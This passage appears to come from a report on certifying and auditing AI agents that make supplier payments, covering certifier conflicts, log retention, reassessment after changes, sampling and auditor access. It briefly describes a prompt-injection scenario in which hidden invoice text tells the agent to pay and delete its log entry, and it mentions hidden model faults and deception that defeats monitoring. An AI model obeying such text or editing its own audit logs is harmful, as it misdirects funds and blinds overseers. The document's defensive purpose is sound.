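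The founders' reply is reasonable as long as AIUC bears a substantial share of the losses. Its February announcement says "leading insurers" offer the cover, so a buyer should ask how much of a claim AIUC itself would pay.

According to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), AIUC also helps companies fix the gaps it finds before it tests them. ISO/IEC 42006 would prohibit a certification body from doing this. According to an AWS listing, the outside auditors can't do preparatory work either, so the separation between preparing companies and assessing them applies to the auditors but not to AIUC. Schellman was the only auditor in February (Schellman, 2026), and others, including BSI, have since joined.

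Even a certifier with no other business has a reason to be lenient, because the company it assesses pays the fee and can choose another certifier next time. Most certifiers also have a reputation to protect, but two well-known failures show that this can be a weak safeguard.

### PIP and the Boeing 737 MAX

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. Around 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system and visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. PIP knew about every visit in advance and hid the evidence. TÜV Rheinland didn't order tests of the implants or inspect the business records, which might have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical silicone. French government inspectors discovered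 the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on signs that something was wrong. German courts rejected claims against TÜV Rheinland, but a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021, by which time some of the women had been waiting a decade for compensation.

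In the Boeing case, the assessors worked for the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. During development, Boeing gave flight-control software called MCAS much more power to push the aircraft's nose down, and key FAA staff didn't know about the change. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

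In a 2016 Boeing survey, whose results a House of Representatives committee later published, 39% of responding employees who did certification work for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure. Still, delegating such work isn't always a mistake. The FAA had done so for decades while flying became much safer, and it would need thousands more engineers to do all the work itself.

TÜV Rheinland was independent but saw little of the product, while the Boeing employees who knew their product well depended on the company for their jobs. Both problems could arise with agents. A provider could show the assessor a carefully configured version and sell another, so the assessor should test the agent as it runs at a customer the assessor chooses. An agent that gets a new tool after the assessor has reviewed the file would also resemble MCAS.

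### Remedies and their costs

Random assignment takes the choice of assessor away from the company. A public agency or an insurer keeps a list of assessors, draws a name and pays a fixed fee from a common fund. In an experiment with pollution auditors in India, a package of reforms that included random assignment made their reports more truthful. However, a company may get an assessor who knows little about payments. The method also needs a long enough list, and AIUC-1 had only one auditor in February 2026.

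Liability gives assessors a reason to look harder. Suppose one assessment in 100 misses a fault that costs the client €600,000, the manufacturer's 24-hour cap. If the assessor had to pay, the expected cost would be €6,000 per assessment, which would raise the €15,600 fee by almost 40%. Some assessors would probably refuse risky clients or write narrower opinions. ISO/IEC 42006 already requires certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent in proportion to their clients' turnover, but this requirement covers failures in certifying the management system, not defects in the clients' products.

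Public registers are much cheaper. They are most useful if they include refusals and withdrawals, because otherwise a company that fails with one certifier can quietly try the next. Companies would object to publishing failures they have since corrected, and registers also face legal obstacles. DAkkS warns that it may be unlawful for the bodies it accredits to store certificate data in the IAF's database, which is outside the EU.

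A regulator can also repeat a sample of assessments without warning. Repeating 5% of them at the full price of €15,600 would add €780 to the cost of each certificate. If a certifier issued 100 certificates in a year and was careless with 20, a random sample of five would include at least one careless assessment about two times in three. The regulator would need staff who can recognise poor work, and they are scarce. Still, this seems the best value of the four remedies, and a government inspection exposed PIP. For many medical devices, EU law now also requires notified bodies to visit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years.

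### Should certification be compulsory?

The case for compulsory certification is that buyers can't inspect how the product works, and small buyers can't afford to test it. If 500 customers each send the software company their own questionnaire, most of the work is duplicated, and the answers are hard to compare with a rival's. A compulsory scheme with one set of tests would let buyers compare results and stop providers from choosing whichever voluntary scheme is easiest to pass.

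The expense would fall more heavily on small firms. A €15,600 assessment would equal 0.013% of the €120 million the manufacturer's agent pays out in a year, but 1.3% of the annual payments for a firm with 40 invoices a month. Large providers would also have more customers to spread the fee over, which could keep new competitors out.

There may not be enough assessors either. If 10,000 firms each needed the 13 days that the April assessment took, the work would occupy 650 people full-time, assuming 200 working days a year. The EU had a similar problem after PIP, when it tightened its rules for medical devices. By October 2022 notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules and issued 1,990 certificates. The EU had to extend the deadlines by several years to keep devices on the market.

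False assurance from a certificate is harder to measure. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to auditors, announced that its AIUC-1 certification "validates" that its agents operate safely. A buyer who believes that may skip the tests that matter for its own use, and would probably trust a certificate required by law even more.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the provider or the deployer must get the certificate. A €60,000 certification of the provider's product costs €120 for each of 500 customers, but it wouldn't have covered the portal, the mandate or the clerks, where most of the manufacturer's problems began. Certifying every deployer would cover those things but cost far more. A reasonable compromise is to require outside certification only of agents that move other people's money, starting with controls that an assessor can test conclusively, such as payment limits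 and the kill switch. When a firm risks its own money, its insurer can demand an assessment, as *Law at the Speed of AI* expects some underwriters of AI liability to do.

### What the manufacturer can infer

The software company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is genuine, and an accredited body issued it in March 2026. The finance director also gets the statement of applicability and goes through both documents with the head of IT.

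| Entry | What they may infer | What they may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| Object: AI management system | The company has procedures for AI risks, and the auditor was satisfied with how it followed them | Agent 5.0 pays the right accounts |
| Standard: ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | The company has assessed the impact of its AI and should have records of this | The agent complies with EU law |
| Scope: development of AI products in Dublin | The audit covered the Dublin office | The team in Kraków, which maintains the payment functions, works the same way |
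| Exclusion: controls on suppliers | The company had a reason that the auditor accepted | Anyone has checked how it monitors the maker of the language model |
| Valid until March 2029 | The certificate can run until then if the yearly audits go well | It is still valid today |

The exclusion made sense when the software company ran its own model. Agent 5.0 uses another company's model, so the finance director asks for a new statement of applicability. She also asks for the yearly audit report due in March 2027 and the payment agent's impact assessment. If the software company refuses to show her any of these, the certificate is of little use to her.

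*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that assessors use to examine an individual AI application step by step. The manufacturer still needs that kind of examination for its own agent. If the documents are in order, the next assessor can spend about a day less on the software company's procedures, which would save €1,200 of the €15,600.

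## Auditing the agent and reassessing it after changes

Neither the software company's certificate nor the April assessment covers what the agent has done since the manufacturer released it. An auditor can examine that only from records, and nobody can reconstruct them a year later, so the firm has to decide what to record before the agent starts work.

### What to record

| Record | Entry for one payment | How an auditor uses it |
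|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The clerk's prompt, and the versions of the model, standing instructions and mandate | Judges the payment by the rules that applied that day |
| Tools called | Each command and the reply to it | Looks for tools missing from the action inventory |
| Data read | Copies of the invoice, order and delivery note as the agent received them | Checks whether anyone has changed a document since |
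| Approvals | Who approved, when, and what was on the screen | Works out whether the clerk could have noticed an error |
| Outcome | The checkpoint's decision, the bank's reference and any refund | Matches the log with the bank statement |

The software company keeps saved versions of the agent, like the one it restored for the April assessment, because entries about single payments don't show how the agent itself has changed. The law firm Bristows also recommends comparing the agent's current behaviour with that of the version the provider assessed, with an automatic alert when the difference passes a threshold.

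### How long to keep the logs

The EU AI Act's duties to keep logs from high-risk systems do not apply yet. Under *Article 19*, providers will have to keep the logs under their control for as long as the system's purpose requires, and for at least six months. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. Providers that are financial institutions will have to keep these logs with the documentation they already hold under financial law.

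The manufacturer's payment agent isn't legally high-risk, so these periods don't apply to it. They would be too short anyway, because if the firm deleted logs after six months, an auditor who arrived in April 2028 would find nothing from before October 2027. The finance director decides to keep the full log for 24 months, which covers the audit year and leaves time for disputes. Tax and accounting law usually requires firms to keep the invoices and payment records for several years longer. Storing the log is practical, since a year's worth takes up only 240 gigabytes even at 5 megabytes per payment.

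If part of the log is on the software company's servers, the contract should require the company to keep it for the same 24 months and hand it over on request.

### Why the agent must not be able to alter the log

In the portal fraud, the agent overwrote a supplier's record and then compared the invoices with it. A log that the agent could edit would have the same weakness. An attacker could hide text in an invoice instructing the agent to make a payment and delete the log entry for it, and the auditor would then be checking the agent against a log it had edited. The agent might also delete old logs without any attack, for example if it were told to free up disk space.

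At the manufacturer, the checkpoint and the payment service write the log, which IT stores where the agent has no login. Software can add entries but can't change or delete them.

IT administrators could still tamper with the storage, so the entries also form a chain. For each new entry, the software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an entry from 3 March, its hash and all later hashes no longer match the entries. An administrator could recalculate the whole chain, but it wouldn't match the insurer's records, because the software emails the latest hash to the insurer every evening.

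A method that exposes later changes to the log can't show that an entry was true or complete when the software wrote it. The auditor still has to compare the log with the bank statement, which comes from outside the firm.

### When to audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the faster something changes, the more often it should be checked. The paper is about the companies that develop the most advanced models, but the idea works for a single agent too.

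| When | What | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Fixed test invoices, a match of log and bank statement, alerts on unusual payments | Software, with a clerk for the alerts |
| Every year | Sampled payments, logins, clerks' catch rates, the kill switch, the software contract | Internal auditor and an outside assessor |
| At once, after an incident or a change of model, tools or mandate | Whatever the event could have affected | Internal auditor, while the agent stays restricted |

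Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and to lapse when any of them no longer holds. They concede that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review. The manufacturer can set its own rule, rerunning 300 test invoices after a minor update and all 3,000 after a switch to a new language model.

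The daily test invoices are meant to catch unannounced changes. IT picks 20 difficult invoices that the agent has always handled the same way and runs them every morning in the test environment on the same model service. If an overnight update changed the agent's answers to one in ten such invoices, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 results changed.

#### Yearly reviews under the trading rules

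RTS 6, which predates AI agents, requires an investment firm's risk managers to write a yearly validation report on its trading systems, controls and continuity plans. The internal auditors, if the firm has any, audit the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must also test its systems at twice the highest volume of the past six months. The manufacturer receives about 320 invoices on its busiest days, so an equivalent test would use about 640 in one day.

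US Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. The SEC found fault with Knight Capital's certification for 2012 because it covered only the existence of processes for maintaining the controls, not whether the controls themselves complied. The manufacturer's yearly statement should therefore include specific results that an outsider can verify, such as "The checkpoint blocked all 140 forbidden payments on 12 April", rather than a general assurance such as "we have appropriate procedures".

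Both rules require a firm to reassess when something changes, without waiting for the yearly review. RTS 6 also requires tests before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm.

### When a change requires a new conformity assessment

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a substantial modification counts as a new system and needs another conformity assessment. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the provider had assessed. If another company makes such a change, it becomes the provider of the modified system.

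Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, traces the idea of a substantial change to EU product safety law. Under the Commission's Blue Guide to that law, a change is substantial if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment by creating a new hazard or raising the level of risk. The guide doesn't require the provider to repeat tests on anything the change doesn't affect.

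These rules do not cover the manufacturer's payment agent, so the legal column below uses the example of a bank's agent that decides on consumer loans and pays them out. The last column lists what the manufacturer should still do with its own agent.

| Change | Substantial modification of the loan agent? | What the manufacturer does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks a tool from a documented list | No, if the provider tested the listed tools | Nothing beyond the usual log entry |
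| Someone connects a new tool | Probably, if the tool affects decisions or adds risks | Updates the inventory, then tests and audits |
| The agent accumulates memory | No, as long as the effects stay within limits the provider set and tested | Saves the memory nightly and reruns 50 old cases each month |
| The supplier silently updates the model | Depends on whether the first assessment covered such updates | Stops the agent until it passes the tests again |
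| The bank raises the spending limit | Probably, if the new limit is above the range the provider assessed | Gets a new signed mandate and tests the checkpoint at the new limit |

These are judgments rather than settled law. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject, according to Schnurr.

The new tool is the easiest of the doubtful cases to judge. A tool that lets the loan agent read applicants' spending history changes what the agent bases its decisions on, while a calendar for booking calls with applicants probably doesn't.

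Changes that come from an agent's memory are harder to classify. Article 43(4) exempts changes in a system that keeps learning from reassessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. Bristows contrasts this planned learning with drift that nobody designed. Suppose the loan agent notes that self-employed applicants often withdraw, and starts asking them for three extra documents. More of them then withdraw, which seems to confirm the note. From outside, this drift looks much like planned learning. The bank can recognise the drift only if it has saved the notes and the provider has set a limit, such as a maximum difference in withdrawal rates between groups.

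Schnurr discusses a supplier that replaces the language model in a recruitment system with a newer one, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. Whether the change is substantial depends on what the first assessment anticipated, so providers have a reason to define that assessment broadly. A plan that allows for "future model versions" should carry little weight unless it also names the tests each new version has to pass, the minimum scores and the fallback if a version fails. Even a good plan won't help if the model's maker updates the model without notice, because the provider won't know to run the tests.

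Raising an agent's spending limit may change its risk even though no code or training data changes. If the loan agent could previously lend €5,000 without a signature and can now lend €50,000, the provider's assessment of human oversight no longer fits the way the bank uses the agent, unless the provider assessed the whole range up to €50,000. Schnurr raises a similar question about an employer that lowers the cut-off for job applicants through the vendor's own settings screen.

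An agent may also need reassessment when a system it works with changes. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. A planned update makes the ratings more accurate, but the alarm system was set up for the old ratings, so it may perform worse even though it hasn't changed. The manufacturer should likewise review the payment agent when its accounting software or fraud filter changes.

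Schnurr wants the guidelines to list changes that do and don't count as substantial. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Such companies would benefit from predictable rules, as would a bank that has to decide whether an update needs a new assessment.

### How many payments to check

The agent makes 48,000 payments a year, worth €120 million. For the audit, a breach is any payment that broke the mandate or that the firm shouldn't have made. Software can check all 48,000 for some breaches, such as a missing signature, an unapproved account or an invoice split in two. A person has to look for the rest, for example by asking the warehouse whether the goods arrived or finding the account number in the signed contract. Checking every payment by hand would take 4,000 hours a year at five minutes each, so the auditor checks a sample.

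If 1% of the payments are in breach, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the rate is 0.1%, the auditor needs about 2,995 payments for the same chance, or about 2,900 after allowing for the fact that no payment is drawn twice. At €80 an hour, the smaller sample costs about €2,000 and the larger one about €20,000.

Even if a sample of 299 contained no bad payments, there could still be almost 480 a year, so spending €20,000 on the larger sample is defensible in the agent's first year. After that, targeted samples are probably a better use of the money.

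The auditor can sample by value, so that every euro, rather than every payment, has the same chance of selection. The auditor lists the payments with a running total, picks a random starting point in the first €400,000, and then takes the payment that contains every 400,000th euro. This selects 300 payments. A €40,000 payment has a 10% chance of selection, and a €2,500 payment has a 0.6% chance. Sampling by value works well for finding errors in large payments, but it is unlikely to catch a fraudster who keeps every invoice small.

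The portal fraud is a useful test of each method. It consisted of three average payments out of 48,000.

| Sample | Payments | Chance of including any of the three | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 299 | 1.9% | €2,000 |
| By value | 300 | 1.9% | €2,000 |
| Every payment made soon after a change of bank details | About 480 | 100% | €3,200 |

The manufacturer pays €7,200 for all three samples. The auditor checks each account number against the signed contract, since the supplier record may be false. The random sample is still necessary because it is the only one that doesn't depend on a guess about where the errors are.

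### What to do about a single breach

Suppose the random sample in April 2028 contains one breach, a payment for pump parts that never arrived. The best estimate is then that about 160 of the year's payments, worth €400,000, were in breach, but the true number could plausibly be as high as 760, or much lower than 160. Even an agent that met the firm's limit of 0.1% would produce at least one breach in a sample of 299 about a quarter of the time. The auditor therefore shouldn't condemn the agent because of one payment, or dismiss the payment as an isolated case.

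The auditor starts by saving the relevant logs and telling the finance director, who has to act on findings and decides whether to restrict the agent in the meantime. The auditor then looks for the cause and finds that in January the warehouse began scanning several delivery notes into one file. The agent reads only the first note and treats every order in the file as delivered. Nobody had changed the model, the tools or the mandate, so nothing had triggered an immediate audit.

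Once the auditor knows the cause, sampling is no longer necessary for this error. Software searches the whole year's payments for those that relied on a file with more than one delivery note, and finds 37, worth €92,500. The goods had arrived in 31 cases. In the other six, the firm had paid €15,000 for goods it had not received, and it asks the suppliers for refunds.

The auditor then draws a fresh sample of 299 from the remaining payments, because a known error can distract the auditor from others. IT changes the checkpoint so that it matches each order number with its own delivery note, and the tester confirms with new invoices that the change works. The firm also adds the search to its daily checks. The auditor keeps the original breach in the report's results, even though the firm has corrected it. If the fresh sample contained an unrelated breach, the finance director would send every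 payment to a clerk until the firm understood the cause.

### New York's experience with compulsory audits

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial AI systems. Its Local Law 144 covers software that makes or largely determines hiring and promotion decisions. DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, says on its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

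The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people from each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

Few audits have become public. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect in July 2023. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. An outsider therefore can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that it doesn't cover, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". Some auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit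 and then declined to publish it.

The published audits also had serious gaps. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 they could find up to November 2024. In 83% of them, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was missing. If all these applicants had belonged to one group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Under a less extreme assumption, the figure was still 28%. Some audits used invented test data, including scores from a random number generator. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023. Some employers had replaced the old report at the same web address, and without version numbers it was hard to tell whether the tool had changed.

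The city department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law missed most of the potential violations found in a later state review. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the review, which the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The department had examined 32 companies' audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same set. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the right department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may since have improved.

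Much of this results from the law's design rather than from auditing itself. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, there is no central register, and a bad result has no direct consequence. Auditing payments is also easier than measuring bias, because the auditor can usually establish whether a payment was correct. But a firm with a payment agent could easily repeat some of the same mistakes, such as auditing test invoices instead of live ones or overwriting last year's report. The manufacturer's insurer should therefore receive every report directly from the auditor, with the agent's version number, and recheck 30 of the sampled payments itself.

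### How much access an auditor needs

An auditor who can only send an agent questions and read its answers has black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this isn't enough, because the auditor can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, may miss rare failures, and can't readily explain the failures they find. With white-box access to the model's internal workings, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently and retrain the model to see what abilities its safeguards hide. The researchers also wanted auditors to see information such as the model's documentation, training data and internal test results.

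Brundage and colleagues use such differences to define four AI Assurance Levels for the leading AI developers. Each level allows more confidence in the audit's conclusion than the one below it.

| Level | Access and duration | Rough cost | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Mainly queries, for several weeks | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
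| 2, moderate | Partial access to internals, internal documents and interviews, for months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Full access to models and staff, over several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous verification, including of hardware | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

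Only the first level was in use when the paper was published in January 2026. The paper recommends that level as a minimum for developers of frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. According to the paper, the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, if investment began soon. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain business from the proposal, although the paper calls for alternatives to letting companies pay their own auditors.

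A manufacturer can't afford an audit that costs 20 times as much as the April assessment, and it doesn't need one to answer most questions about payments. Its auditor has only black-box access to the language model but can inspect the complete log, the checkpoint's code, the bank statements and the warehouse, which is enough to establish where the money went and whether the controls worked.

This isn't enough to rule out a hidden fault in the model, such as one that appears only when an invoice contains a particular phrase. The model's maker is unlikely to open its systems to one customer's auditor, so the finance director asks the software company for a summary of any independent audit of the model, including how much access the auditors had. The manufacturer has to rely on the checkpoint for any risk that remains.
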